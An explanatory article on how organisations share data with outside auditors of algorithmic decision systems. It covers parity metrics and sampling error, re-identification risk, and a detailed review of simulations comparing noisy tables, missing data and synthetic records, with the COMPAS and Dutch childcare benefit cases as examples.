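# Sharing data for third-party algorithm audits: which practices keep results accurate and private, and which mislead auditors

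## What an outside audit measures and why it needs personal data

An algorithm audit tests whether an automated decision system does what the law requires, or what the public or its maker expects. Employers use such systems to sort job applications, courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and welfare offices use them to pick out claims for investigation. Many audits test only whether the system treats groups of people differently, such as women and men, or Black and white defendants. To find out, an auditor needs to know what the system decided about real people, which group each person belongs to and, often, what happened to them afterwards. All of this data is sensitive, and the organisation that holds it usually removes some of it or makes it less precise before sharing it with an outsider, or doesn't share it at all.

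### Who audits whom

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes the conventional division of audits into three kinds. In a first-party audit, a company tests its own product. In a second-party audit, the auditor is a contractual partner or someone that partner hires, as when a public agency checks facial recognition software for bias before buying it. In a third-party audit, the auditor is an independent body.

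People disagree about what independence requires. Raji and colleagues count an organisation as independent even if the company engaged it for the audit, as Facebook engaged a non-profit in 2018 to assess its entry into Myanmar, and they note that work by journalists and academics is not conventionally called an audit. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) classes anyone under contract to the developer as a second party. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) classes even an outside contractor's evaluation as self-assessment unless there are safeguards against conflicts of interest. For questions about data, the contract is probably the most useful dividing line, because an auditor without one usually cannot insist on better data than the organisation chooses to release.

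Outside audits matter because other audits have missed problems. Raji and colleagues recount that the US government's own regular tests of facial recognition did not measure differences between demographic groups until researchers published the *Gender Shades* audit. Later government tests found that the software could get Asian and African American faces wrong up to 100 times as often as those of white men. Raji and colleagues also surveyed audit systems in finance, health, transport and other fields, and found that all of them gave auditors some way to get confidential information, which most outside auditors of algorithms lack. Even a formally independent auditor may depend on the audited organisation for data. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023) bars auditors with a job or a financial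 stake at the employer or the software vendor, but in its worked example the vendor supplies the records.

### Measuring a gap between two groups

Suppose an employer uses an algorithm to decide which applicants get an interview. There are 600 applicants from group A and 400 from group B, and all of them later take a skills test that shows who was qualified. (Real employers rarely learn whether the people they turned away were qualified.) For each group, the auditor counts four outcomes, which together make up a confusion matrix.

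| Outcome | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified and invited (true positives) | 240 | 124 |
| Qualified but rejected (false negatives) | 60 | 76 |
| Unqualified but invited (false positives) | 60 | 28 |
| Unqualified and rejected (true negatives) | 240 | 172 |

A parity metric reduces these counts to one number that compares the groups. The simplest is the statistical parity difference, which is one group's rate of positive decisions minus the other's, so zero means parity. The algorithm invited 152 of 400 people in group B, or 38%, and 300 of 600 in group A, or 50%, so the difference (B minus A) is −12 percentage points.

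The impact ratio divides one of the same two rates by the other, so 38% over 50% gives 0.76. New York City's rule requires this calculation for hiring software, with the highest group's selection rate always as the denominator. The usual warning level of 0.8 comes from the "four-fifths rule" in the US Code of Federal Regulations (2024). That rule's legal standing is now in doubt, though this doesn't affect how the ratio is calculated. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) announced an opinion against the guidelines that contain the rule. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the federal employment regulator has sent the White House a proposal to rescind them for review.

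Neither number uses the skills test. A gap in invitations could in principle arise because fewer people in one group were qualified, and here that explanation fails, since half of each group was. Metrics based on errors deal with the point directly:

- The true positive rate is the share of qualified people whom the algorithm invited: 240 of 300 in group A (80%) and 124 of 200 in group B (62%), a gap of −18 points.
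- The false positive rate is the share of unqualified people whom it invited: 60 of 300 (20%) and 28 of 200 (14%), a gap of −6 points.

Some auditors average the two gaps into an average odds difference, which here is −12 points. How to interpret the sign depends on what the algorithm predicts. A false positive helps the applicant in hiring, but when the algorithm predicts crime or fraud, it means someone is wrongly accused, so the group with the higher false positive rate is harmed.

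### Sampling error and wrong conclusions

The auditor wants to know about the algorithm, which will go on to judge other people, and a different thousand applicants would have produced slightly different rates. This chance variation is sampling error. A 95% confidence interval puts a range on it. For a difference between two rates p with group sizes n, the standard approximation is:

gap ± 1.96 × √( p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A + p_B(1 − p_B)/n_B )

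In the example, the margin of error is 6.2 points, so the interval runs from −18.2 to −5.8. If auditors drew many such samples and built an interval from each, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true gap. Zero lies outside this interval, so chance alone is a poor explanation for the observed gap.

The same thousand records support some conclusions better than others. A comparable interval for the impact ratio is about 0.66 to 0.88, which is good evidence of a gap but does not establish that the true ratio is below 0.8. The false positive gap depends only on the 500 unqualified applicants, and its interval, −12.6 to +0.6, includes zero.

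*Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) simulates audits on deliberately degraded data and sorts the wrong conclusions into three types. The auditor can find no gap where one exists (a missed disparity), find a gap where none exists (a false alarm), or name the wrong group as disadvantaged (a reversed finding). A reversed finding may be the worst of the three, because anyone who acts on it will widen the real gap.

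How often sampling error produces these mistakes depends heavily on the number of records. Suppose that the true invitation rates are 50% and 38%, that the groups keep their 60:40 proportions, and that the auditor reports a gap only when the interval excludes zero. The formula then gives roughly these figures:

| Records the auditor receives | Margin on either side of the estimate | Chance of missing the gap | Chance that the estimate points to the wrong group |
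|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.2 points | 3% | under 0.01% |
| 250 | 12.4 points | 53% | 3% |
| 100 | 19.7 points | 78% | 12% |

With 250 records, the auditor is slightly more likely to miss a difference that large than to detect it. The last column is less worrying if the auditor draws a conclusion only when the whole interval is on one side of zero. With 100 records, the whole interval would fall on the wrong side less than once in a thousand tries. An auditor who reports only the estimate doesn't have this protection. When there is no true gap, this procedure still reports one about 5 times in 100, regardless of the number of records.

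These calculations assume that the records are a fair sample. Suppose the employer deletes incomplete files before sharing the data, and 80 of those files belong to rejected applicants from group B. The auditor now sees 152 invitations among 320 people, a rate of 47.5%. The gap shrinks from −12 points to −2.5, the impact ratio rises to 0.95, and the confidence interval runs from −9.3 to +4.3, which includes zero and excludes the true gap. The auditor could not detect the deletion from these calculations. A confidence interval accounts for chance variation in sampling but not for changes made to the data beforehand, so a larger file altered in the same way would only make the auditor more confident of the wrong answer.

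### Three levels of access

What an auditor can calculate and check depends on the form in which they receive the data. Zaccour and colleagues distinguish three levels, each with precedents.

At the most restricted level, the auditor gets only summary tables, typically a confusion matrix for each group. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights used such tables in 2021 to examine the algorithm the Dutch tax administration had used to look for fraud in childcare allowance claims. It had no individual records and could not run the algorithm, but its comparison still served in legal proceedings as evidence of indirect discrimination. These tables are enough to calculate every metric above, but the auditor cannot use them to regroup people, for example to look at older women separately, or to find out why a gap exists.

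A second possibility is record-level data, with one row per person that includes the algorithm's output. If the rows lack outputs, the auditor can sometimes get them by submitting the rows to the algorithm, which is nearly equivalent as long as the rows contain everything the algorithm uses. In both cases, the auditor can choose the groups and metrics and inspect unusual cases.

An audit is hardest when the auditor has record-level data but no outputs and no way to query the algorithm. The auditor then has to use knowledge of the organisation's model type and setup to train a replica on part of the records, and measure gaps on the rest. Any difference between the replica and the original affects the result. The French digital rights group La Quadrature du Net had even less information in 2023. It rebuilt the family allowance fund's fraud detection model without a set of real labelled records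 and tested the copy on invented typical claimants.

The best-known audit that used records with outputs is probably the 2016 study of COMPAS by the American newsroom ProPublica. COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the reporters used a public records request to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people whom the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, had scored in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 scored before trial. The scores didn't show who went on to reoffend, so the reporters downloaded around 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. They used the sheriff's office's classification of each person's race.

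They counted a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending, and measured reoffending by a new arrest within two years. Among Black defendants who were not rearrested, 805 of 1,795 had a medium or high score, a false positive rate of 44.9%. Among white defendants who were not rearrested, it was 349 of 1,488, or 23.5%. By the formula above, the gap is 21.4 points, give or take about 3, which is too large to attribute to sampling error. False negatives were more common among white defendants, since 47.7% of those who were rearrested had a low score, compared with 28.0% of rearrested Black defendants.

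COMPAS's maker, Northpointe, answered that the tool was unbiased because, in ProPublica's summary of its position, it sorted Black and white defendants correctly at roughly the same rate. The reporters' own counts support the claim of similar accuracy, since 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants with a medium or high score were rearrested. Both sides had correct numbers but used different metrics. (An arrest is also an imperfect measure of crime, since it depends partly on whom the police choose to stop.) Because ProPublica held individual records, it could calculate either metric, and other people could check its work. *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in how the reporters had built their two-year file. They kept too many reoffenders in it, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. A flaw like this can affect one parity metric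 much more than another. It distorted the share of high scorers who reoffended, the kind of figure that supports Northpointe's case, but barely changed the false positive and false negative rates, because each is calculated only among people with the same outcome.

### What the people in the data risk

ProPublica needed names and birth dates to join its two sets of records. Even with them, a check of 400 random cases found wrong matches in 3.75%. Having the data holder match the records and then delete the names before sharing them protects people much less than one would expect.

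In *Anonymization*, Gadotti, Rocher and colleagues (2024) trace the problem to the fact that nearly every record in a dataset is unique if it contains enough details. Someone who already knows those details about a person can find that person's row and read the rest of it. In the 1990s, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found the record of William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts, in a medical insurance dataset by comparing dates of birth, sexes and postal codes with the public voter roll.

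The man Sweeney identified as Weld could have been someone else with the same details. *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2019) gives a way to calculate the chance that such a match is right. If a fraction p of people share a set of details, the chance that a particular person with those details is the only one in a population of n is (1 − p)^(n − 1). For example, if one person in ten million has a given combination, the chance in a state of six million people is about 55%. Each extra detail makes p smaller and brings the chance closer to 100%. The three details Sweeney used gave a 77% chance that she had the right man, and adding his number of children would have raised it to 99.8%. The researchers estimate that 99.98% of people in Massachusetts would be unique on 15 demographic details.

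Their results also weaken the case for releasing only a random sample of records so that nobody can be sure of a match. The researchers fitted their statistical model to 1% of a US census population and used it to predict which individuals were unique. When the model put the probability above 95%, it was wrong about 5% of the time. Replacing names with coded tokens, which still allows two files to be joined, is not clearly safe either. In *Re-identification risk for common privacy preserving patient matching strategies* (2025), simulations that paired such tokens with a few demographic details showed re-identification rates rising sharply as the population grew towards national size.

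Audit data are hard to share safely because the details that make a person easy to identify are often the ones the auditor needs. A record that lists someone's race, sex, age and district alongside a risk score and an arrest is useful for measuring discrimination, but it could seriously harm that person if a neighbour or employer saw it. Two newer techniques are meant to address this problem. Differential privacy uses random noise to guarantee that adding or removing any one person's data barely changes the distribution of what an organisation publishes. Synthetic data are artificial records drawn from a statistical model that the organisation has fitted to the real ones.

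Every technique has to be tested on whether the auditor still reaches the right conclusion about whether there is a gap and whom it harms, and on what a recipient of the data can learn about one person. Even a table of counts can reveal information about an individual. If only three people from a small group had applied for the job in the example, and the table put all three under "unqualified and rejected", anyone who knew that a colleague was among them would learn that colleague's result.

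## A side-by-side test of five ways audit data gets worse

In *Access Denied*, Zaccour and colleagues ran the same simulated audits on data degraded in five ways: noise added to summary tables, smaller samples, missing columns, values missing from one group only, and synthetic records. The simulation let them compare each degraded audit with one on intact data, which real auditors can rarely do. They measured only the effect on audit findings and did not try to re-identify anyone in the altered data, so the results do not show how much privacy each change provides.

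### The simulated audits

One case uses records on 25,835 people whom the state of Georgia paroled between 2013 and 2015. A simulated organisation trains a model to predict which of them will reoffend within three years, and the auditor compares Black people with white people. The other case uses survey data from 2015 to 2018 on 221,702 people with low incomes in New York State. The model predicts who has public health insurance, so that an agency can direct help to people without it, and the auditor compares white people with a combined group of Black and Native American people. The two groups are fairly balanced in Georgia, where 57% are Black, but in New York the smaller group makes up only about a fifth.

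The organisation trains its model on 70% of the records and the auditor gets the other 30%, which is about 7,750 people in Georgia and 66,500 in New York. Both models use XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. They predict correctly for 68% of people in Georgia and 77% in New York. Three other types of model gave similar results. To put a range on each parity metric, the auditor uses bootstrapping, which means drawing a new sample from the audit file, allowing repeats, and recalculating the metric 500 times. The researchers repeat the procedure for 100 random splits of the data. The 95% confidence interval from the intact files is the baseline, which stands in for the truth. The researchers then damage the audit file and run the audit again.

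The study uses two measures to compare the damaged audit with the baseline. The first is whether the damaged audit's interval supports the same conclusion as the baseline. If it doesn't, the auditor has missed a disparity, raised a false alarm or reversed the finding. The second is an overlap score, the share of the damaged audit's results that fall inside the baseline interval. Nearly all the figures in the study's tables are overlap scores.

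The main metric is the statistical parity difference in Georgia and the average odds difference in New York. Both models had fairly small racial gaps. To test a large gap, the researchers made a second version of each case by changing people's group labels. They put 95% of the people with a positive prediction into the disadvantaged group and the rest into the other group.

The plus and minus signs in the paper are easy to misread. The researchers subtract the privileged group's rate from the underprivileged group's. They interpret a negative number to mean that the model more often predicts that Black people will reoffend, which is right only if the rate counts the favourable prediction, that someone will not reoffend. A gap of −0.07 therefore means that Black people received the favourable prediction 7 percentage points less often than white people. In New York, the favourable prediction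 is that a person lacks insurance, which gets that person help. A negative gap there means that the model more often wrongly assumes that Black people already have cover.

### Noise in summary tables

To test the case where auditors get only summary tables, the researchers added differentially private noise to the confusion matrices, with ε ranging from 0.01 to 10. The noise changes each count by 1/ε on average, which is 2 people at ε = 0.5 and 20 people at ε = 0.05.

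Applying differential privacy to the tables was the least harmful of the five treatments. With 1,000 people in the tables, the auditor could draw reliable conclusions when ε was about 0.5 or higher. With more than 5,000 people, ε = 0.05 was enough. On the full audit files, all the results at ε = 0.5 fell inside the baseline interval, in both states and for both small and large gaps. At ε = 0.05, between 63% and 99% of the results did.

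*Differentially Private Confidence Intervals for Relative Risk and Odds Ratio* (2026) supports this result with tests on ratios between two groups' rates, the same kind of number as the impact ratio. In one test table, with tens of thousands of people and a few hundred events, the ratio was 0.550 without noise and averaged 0.551 at ε = 0.5, while the confidence interval widened from 0.264 to 0.298. In tables with small counts, the ratios became highly unstable under strong privacy.

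Small counts are common in audits that combine characteristics, such as those comparing older Black women with everyone else. Zaccour and colleagues tested only two groups at a time, but they warn that noise could seriously undermine comparisons between narrower groups, whose members may also need the most protection.

### Damage to individual records

The other four treatments apply to record-level data. The table gives overlap scores for an auditor who can obtain the model's outputs. "Own gap" is the model's actual disparity, and "enlarged gap" is the version with changed group labels. CTGAN and PrivBayes are two of the four programs the researchers used to generate synthetic records.

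| Treatment | Georgia, own gap | Georgia, enlarged gap | New York, own gap | New York, enlarged gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of records kept | 72% | 65% | 70% | 64% |
| Weakest column removed | 93% | 12% | 61% | 51% |
| Six weakest columns removed | 92% | under 1% | 5% | under 1% |
| 1% of key values missing in one group | 95% | 86% | 61% | 49% |
| 5% of key values missing in one group | 73% | under 1% | 50% | 5% |
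| 20% of key values missing in one group | 4% | under 1% | 24% | under 1% |
| Synthetic records (CTGAN) | 3% | under 1% | 6% | under 1% |
| Synthetic records (PrivBayes) | 7% | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |

**Smaller samples.** With fewer records, the estimates kept the same center but varied more, especially below 1,000 people. When the true gap was −0.07, over 10% of samples of 1,000 and 25% of samples of 500 gave a positive number, which would lead an auditor to think that the Georgia model slightly disadvantaged white people. With the enlarged gap, estimates were very unlikely to have the wrong sign, but small samples could still greatly misstate the gap's size.

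The reversal rates are much higher than sampling error alone would produce. For groups of these proportions, the standard formula gives a reversal rate of roughly 1% for samples of 1,000 and 5% for samples of 500. Part of the difference probably comes from the simulation's design, since the organisation trains a new model for every split and the auditor resamples a file that is already a sample. Someone auditing one fixed system faces fewer sources of variation.

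**Missing columns.** The researchers ranked the model's 18 inputs by how much each contributed to its predictions, then removed them one by one, starting with the weakest. Missing columns matter only if the auditor has to run the incomplete rows through the model. If the organisation has already included the model's outputs in the file, a missing column doesn't change the parity metrics.

The researchers judge the results unreliable after five to seven columns are removed in Georgia, but after only two or three in New York, where the model's predictions draw on more inputs. When the gap is enlarged, the estimates move towards zero, so the auditor tends to underestimate the disparity or miss it. The researchers also report similar patterns across metrics, but their own scores vary a good deal. In Georgia with the enlarged gap, for example, removing the weakest column leaves an overlap of 12%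 for the statistical parity difference and 85% for the gap in true positive rates.

**Values missing from one group.** The auditor has every column, but only the disadvantaged group has missing values. The researchers deleted between 1% and 60% of the values in the model's five most important columns. Across all cases and metrics, the average overlap was 72% with 1% of values missing, 37% with 5% and 6% with 20%.

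Where the model had treated the groups about equally, the missing values made the audit exaggerate the gap, because the model now had complete rows for one group and incomplete rows for the other. Where the gap was large, the audit understated it, though usually not by enough to change the conclusion. An auditor can at least count the empty cells in each group. If the same values were already missing when the organisation made its real decisions, the extra gap is part of how the system treats people, and the auditor should report it.

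**Synthetic records.** The researchers fitted four generators to real audit records (7,500 from Georgia and 20,000 from New York) and had each produce 100 artificial samples of the same size. Three of them, Gaussian Copula, CTGAN and CopulaGAN, come from a widely used software library and have no formal privacy guarantee. The fourth, PrivBayes, is differentially private, and the researchers ran it at ε = 1 and ε = 5.

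All four generators understated every gap in the real data. The first three produced larger gaps when the real gap was larger, but PrivBayes produced near-parity every time, with the same confidence intervals for the models' own gaps and the enlarged ones. Its best score, an 84% overlap for the gap in true positive rates in Georgia, is therefore weak evidence of accuracy, because a generator that always produces near-parity will score well whenever the real gap is small.

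Other researchers have had better results with synthetic data. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) covers a setting where the organisation's own records lacked group labels and outside data, such as a census, supplied them. Parity metrics from the synthetic test data closely matched those from real data. *Quantitative Auditing of AI Fairness with Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2025) reports mixed results. The largest errors were in metrics that compare how trustworthy a prediction is for each group. They were about 0.16 in one test on census income data and over 0.1 in a test on the COMPAS data. Errors that large would obscure a gap like Georgia's 0.07.

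Zaccour and colleagues also tried a different use of differential privacy, in which the organisation adds noise while training the model. This protects the people in the training data but not those in the audit file. It lowered accuracy in Georgia from 67% to between 62% and 64%. The auditor could still measure gaps in these models but needed more records. When the gap was enlarged, missing columns changed the results more than they did for ordinary models.

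### When the auditor has to rebuild the model

When the simulated auditor had no model outputs and could not query the model, it trained a replica on 70% of the audit file and measured gaps on the remaining 30%. With complete data, an auditor using the replica got about the same overlap scores as one using the real model when both measured gaps on the same number of people.

An auditor who has to train a replica needs far more records than one who has the real outputs. To get at least 90% of results inside the baseline interval in Georgia, the auditor would need roughly 20,000 people, about 160% more than the original 7,750. Only 30% of them, about 6,000, would be left for measuring the gap after the replica is trained. An auditor with the real outputs reaches the same score with about 6,200 people. Nearly all the extra records therefore go into training the replica, and the replica adds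 little error.

Damaged data affected the replica differently from the real model. With 20% of key values missing from one group in Georgia, the overlap for the model's own gap was 64% using a replica and 4% using the real model. This is probably because a replica trained on incomplete rows learns to work without the missing values, while the original model first receives incomplete rows during the audit. But the replica's steadier estimates weren't necessarily more accurate. In the enlarged-gap cases, the replica consistently understated the disparity, and when its main inputs were missing, the auditor concluded that there was no disparity.

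The auditor in this test also had advantages that few real auditors have. The researchers assumed the auditor knew the model's type and settings, and the audit file came from the same population as the training data. They expect the method to mislead auditors under less ideal conditions, and recommend that organisations provide outputs or query access instead.

### How far the numbers can be trusted

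The main weakness is that the researchers created large gaps by assigning people to groups according to the model's predictions. The paper is unclear about whether people with negative predictions kept their original group labels or all moved to the privileged group. A rough calculation from the Georgia model's reported accuracy gives a gap of about 60 percentage points in the first case and 90 in the second. Both are far larger than the 21-point gap in false positive rates that ProPublica found in COMPAS.

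Labels that follow the model's predictions also bias the test. Any treatment that changes some predictions but not the labels will almost always shrink the gap, because nearly everyone started in the group that matched their prediction. This affects the results for missing columns, missing values and replicas. The labels probably also made the task harder for the synthetic data generators, which had to reproduce a label that depended on a complicated model's output. Real disparities usually arise because the groups differ in the information the model uses, and they may not shrink in the same way. The enlarged-gap columns of the table are therefore poor evidence of how much disparity a real audit would miss. The own-gap cases don't have this problem, and the synthetic records did badly in those too.

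The same labels may explain an odd result for replicas. In the enlarged Georgia case, the replica's overlap score is 68% with complete records and under 1% without the weakest column. Removing one unimportant input can hardly make that much difference, and the paper doesn't explain it. Perhaps the researchers tied the labels to the replica's predictions in one experiment and to the original model's in the other.

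An auditor can reach the right conclusion even when the overlap score is low. At ε = 0.5 with 1,000 people, only 41% of results for the enlarged Georgia gap fell inside the baseline interval, yet the researchers rightly count this setting as reliable, because an auditor would still see a large gap in the right direction. The score also depends on the size of the original file, because a bigger file has a narrower baseline interval, which is harder to hit. Keeping 3% of the records leaves about 230 people in Georgia and 2,000 in New York, but the scores for the model's own gap are almost the same (24% in Georgia and 23% in New York). The overlap score shows how much precision is lost under a treatment, but an auditor deciding whether a file is good enough needs to know how often it leads to the wrong conclusion, and the study gives few numbers for that.

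A few figures in the preprint by Zaccour and colleagues also look wrong. The overlap scores for noisy tables on the models' own gaps are identical for 5,000 and 1,000 people. A more detailed table in the appendix matches the figures for 1,000, so those for 5,000 are probably a copying error. For PrivBayes records combined with a replica in Georgia, the main text gives an overlap of 7%, while the appendix gives 24% to 27%. These discrepancies don't reverse any findings, but the figures should not be used as benchmarks.

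The simulations are also simpler than most real audits. The models made yes-or-no predictions about two groups, and the auditor knew everyone's group and true outcome. The researchers estimate that even with good data, an auditor needs at least several hundred records per group, so an audit of many small groups would need far more than 1,000 records in total. They also tested each kind of damage separately, but an organisation might well send an auditor a small file with some columns removed and more gaps for one group than another. The researchers expect such a combination to make the data unusable.

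### What the researchers recommend

*Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025), a plain-language account of the study, calls for organisations to publish at least summary statistics. The full paper suggests publishing them with differential privacy, without waiting for a freedom of information request. The researchers also say organisations should consult independent researchers about which groups to compare, and tell auditors the sample size and the privacy budget. Because summary tables can't show why a gap exists, they also want auditors to have real, complete records under secure access controls, or tools for analysing them remotely. They advise against using synthetic data for audits altogether.

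The case for noisy tables is the strongest part of the test because it doesn't depend on the artificial labels. The evidence against synthetic data is also fairly strong for the four generators tested, but it can't rule out a better one. The researchers consider removing columns safe as long as the important ones remain, but an auditor who doesn't know the model's inputs can't check that. A safer rule, which follows from the researchers' own design, is that an organisation that removes columns should include the model's original outputs, so that the removal can't affect the parity metrics.

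They also argue that when an audit of an opaque system finds a worrying disparity, people should take it seriously even if the data are imperfect, because incomplete data are more likely to hide disparities than to create them. This was true in most of their tests. The exception was when values were missing from one group, which made models with little disparity look unfair. Before relying on a finding of disparity, an auditor should therefore check whether one group's records have more missing values than the other's.

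## Summary tables and added noise

In simulations by Zaccour and colleagues, noisy summary tables misled auditors less than any other altered data. This is partly because a confusion matrix for each group contains everything needed to calculate a group parity metric. Auditors who get these tables instead of the records lose nothing they need for that calculation, but they lose a good deal of information needed for other purposes.

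### What four counts per group are enough for

A group parity metric uses only each person's group, the algorithm's decision and the true outcome, so counting how many people share each combination of the three preserves all the relevant information. An auditor could use the eight counts in the hiring example to write out a file of 1,000 rows and three columns that matches the employer's own file except for row order. Any metric, confidence interval or bootstrap that uses only those columns will come out the same.

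The tables also let the auditor choose the metric. Among the people the algorithm invited, 240 of 300 in group A (80%) and 124 of 152 in group B (82%) were qualified. On this measure, which resembles the one that favoured Northpointe in the COMPAS dispute, the algorithm treats the groups almost equally. Yet it invites 80% of the qualified people in group A and only 62% of those in group B. An auditor with the full tables can report both results. If the employer releases only its preferred rate, nobody can recover the four counts from it.

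This holds for yes-or-no decisions. If an algorithm gives scores from 1 to 10, as COMPAS does, someone has to choose a cut-off before filling in a confusion matrix, and a gap between groups at one cut-off may disappear at another. A table with a separate row for each score avoids this problem but needs 20 counts per group instead of four. If nobody knows the true outcomes, only two counts per group remain, and the auditor can compare selection rates but not errors.

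### What the tables leave out

The auditor can't tell from the eight counts why qualified people in group B do worse. The algorithm might penalise career breaks, or the employer might have trained it on biased managers' decisions. To tell these apart, the auditor needs the information that went into the algorithm. The auditor also can't check whether similar applicants got the same answer, because the table puts everyone who passed the skills test together, whether they barely passed or came top.

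Another limit is that somebody has to think of a group before anyone can make a table for it. Suppose an employer has 50 applicants in each of four groups and hires these numbers:

| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 50 of 100 |
| White applicants | 10 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 50 of 100 |
| Total | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 100 of 200 |

An employer hires Black women a quarter as often as white women, but its separate hiring tables by race and by sex both show perfect parity. An auditor who has only these tables cannot discover the disparity, because the totals would be the same if the employer had hired 25 people from each combination of race and sex.

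### How pooling reverses a finding

Combining tables can do worse than hide a gap. In this example, an employer fills two jobs:

| | Group A hired | Group B hired | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 40 of 50 (80%) | 140 of 200 (70%) | −10 points |
| Job 2 | 60 of 200 (30%) | 10 of 50 (20%) | −10 points |
| Both jobs | 100 of 250 (40%) | 150 of 250 (60%) | +20 points |

Group B's hiring rate is 10 points below group A's in each job but 20 points above it when the jobs are pooled, and every number is correct. This reversal, called Simpson's paradox, occurs because most of group B applied for job 1, where the employer hires most applicants, and most of group A applied for job 2, where it rejects most. The pooled rates therefore mix the effect of the employer's decisions with the effect of who applied where.

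An auditor who received only the bottom row would calculate an impact ratio of 0.67 and conclude that group A was disadvantaged. The 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from about 11 to 29 points, so this reversed finding would look well supported. With a table for each job, the auditor can correct the error by weighting both groups to the same mix of jobs. If half of each group had applied for each job, the hiring rates would be 55% for A and 45% for B, which restores the 10-point gap.

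Whether to use separate tables for each job depends on how applicants were sorted into jobs. If applicants chose their own jobs, separate tables describe the employer's decisions best. But if the employer's software recommended job 2 to group A, the auditor should measure that sorting too, and separate tables would hide it. Readers of a published summary, such as those from the hiring audits that New York City requires, need to know which results it combines.

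### The Dutch childcare benefit investigation

The Dutch tax authority pursued suspected fraud in childcare allowances so harshly that some parents had to repay large sums over small mistakes. In 2020 a parliamentary inquiry called this an "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned. Several dozen parents complained to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights that the authority had also discriminated against people of foreign descent.

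Zaccour and colleagues cite the Institute's investigation as an audit based solely on confusion matrices, with a comparison by gender. The 2022 report by the Institute (College voor de Rechten van de Mens), *Vooronderzoek naar de vermeende discriminerende effecten van de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen*, gives a different account. The Institute had individual records on everyone who received the allowance in 2014 (527,838 people) and 2018 (664,036 people), and made the tables itself. It mainly compared people of foreign and Dutch descent. The investigators worked at the tax authority on the authority's laptops. According to Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, data protection rules kept the records inside the authority's systems, and arranging access took about five months for each set.

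For each enforcement practice, the Institute made a table with two rows, for people of foreign and Dutch descent, and two columns, for people the authority had selected and people it had not. The tables did not record whether someone had committed fraud, so they contained only half of a confusion matrix. The Institute could compare how often the authority selected people in each group, but not how often it was wrong.

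| Practice in 2014 | Selected, foreign descent | Selected, Dutch descent | Difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Calculator" checks | 16.56% | 10.37% | 6.2 points | 1.69 |
| Risk classification algorithm | 2.69% | 0.33% | 2.4 points | 8.39 |
| "High allowance, high risk" rule | 2.63% | 0.48% | 2.2 points | 5.60 |
| CAF fraud investigations | 1.05% | 0.07% | 1.0 point | 16.10 |
| Any of these | 21.38% | 11.03% | 10.4 points | 2.19 |

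An odds ratio divides one group's odds of selection (people selected over people not selected) by the other group's. It is close to the ratio of the two selection rates when selection is rare, but larger when selection is common. In the bottom row, the odds ratio is 2.19, but people of foreign descent were 1.94 times as likely to face a check. Of the four practices, the calculator checks have the largest difference and the smallest odds ratio, while the CAF investigations have the smallest difference and the largest odds ratio. An auditor who looked only at differences might have dismissed the CAF investigations, even though they singled out people of foreign descent most strongly.

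Because the Institute had records, it could define the groups itself. It counted people as of foreign descent if they had a foreign nationality, with or without a Dutch one, or had immigrated after 1989. In 2018, comparing people by dual nationality alone gave an odds ratio of 1.18 for all checks together, while the broader definition gave 1.33. A ready-made table by dual nationality would have understated the gap, partly because it would have put people with only a foreign nationality in the comparison group.

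The Institute also used the records to test whether pooling different groups had produced the result. It split the 2014 figures by type of childcare, sex and number of children. In every subgroup, the authority had selected people of foreign descent more often. The rates were 19.2% and 7.9% among parents who used childminders, and 20.6% and 11.1% among those who used childcare centres. So none of these three characteristics explains the gap by itself. The Institute did not publish a breakdown by income, which helps to determine the size of the allowance, so pooling people with different incomes could still have produced the gap.

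The Institute didn't need to rule out every other explanation, because it reads European case law to mean that a considerably higher percentage of affected people in one group is enough for a presumption of indirect discrimination. The tax authority then has to prove in each individual case that it did not break the law. To decide what counts as considerably higher, the Institute imagined a population with equal numbers of people of foreign and Dutch descent. In Equinet's example, the high-allowance rule had an odds ratio of 3.52 in 2018, so 78 of every 100 people selected from this population would be of foreign descent. The Institute concluded that there was enough evidence for the presumption.

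### How exact tables expose one person

Most outside auditors can't work on the data holder's premises, so they rely on what it releases. Comparing two exact tables can reveal information about one person, even when every count is large. Suppose the employer in the first hiring example publishes the confusion matrix for group B, with counts of 124, 76, 28 and 172. An auditor then asks for the same table without people aged 60 or over, and gets 124, 76, 28 and 171. Subtracting one table from the other leaves a single applicant, who was 60 or over, failed the skills test and didn't get an interview, so anyone who knows who that applicant was now knows the test result.

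A rule against publishing small counts wouldn't have prevented this, since the smallest number in either table is 28. LinkedIn applies such a rule when it tells advertisers roughly how many members fit a description, giving no figure below 300. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, got around it by asking about combinations of criteria, asking again about the parts, and subtracting to work out the smaller counts.

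Another of LinkedIn's rules limited the researchers' audit of whether the site showed job adverts to men and women equally. LinkedIn doesn't report the sex of the people who see an advert, so the researchers inferred it from the recipients' counties. But LinkedIn hides the figure for any county with fewer than three recipients, which left between 31% and 44% of recipients unaccounted for. For instance, it showed one advert for delivery drivers 806 times, and the researchers could attribute 241 of these to men and 233 to women. The other 332 could have been all women or all men, so the men's share could have been anything from 30% to 71%. The researchers thought the hidden recipients were probably spread evenly enough not to change their conclusions, but they couldn't check.

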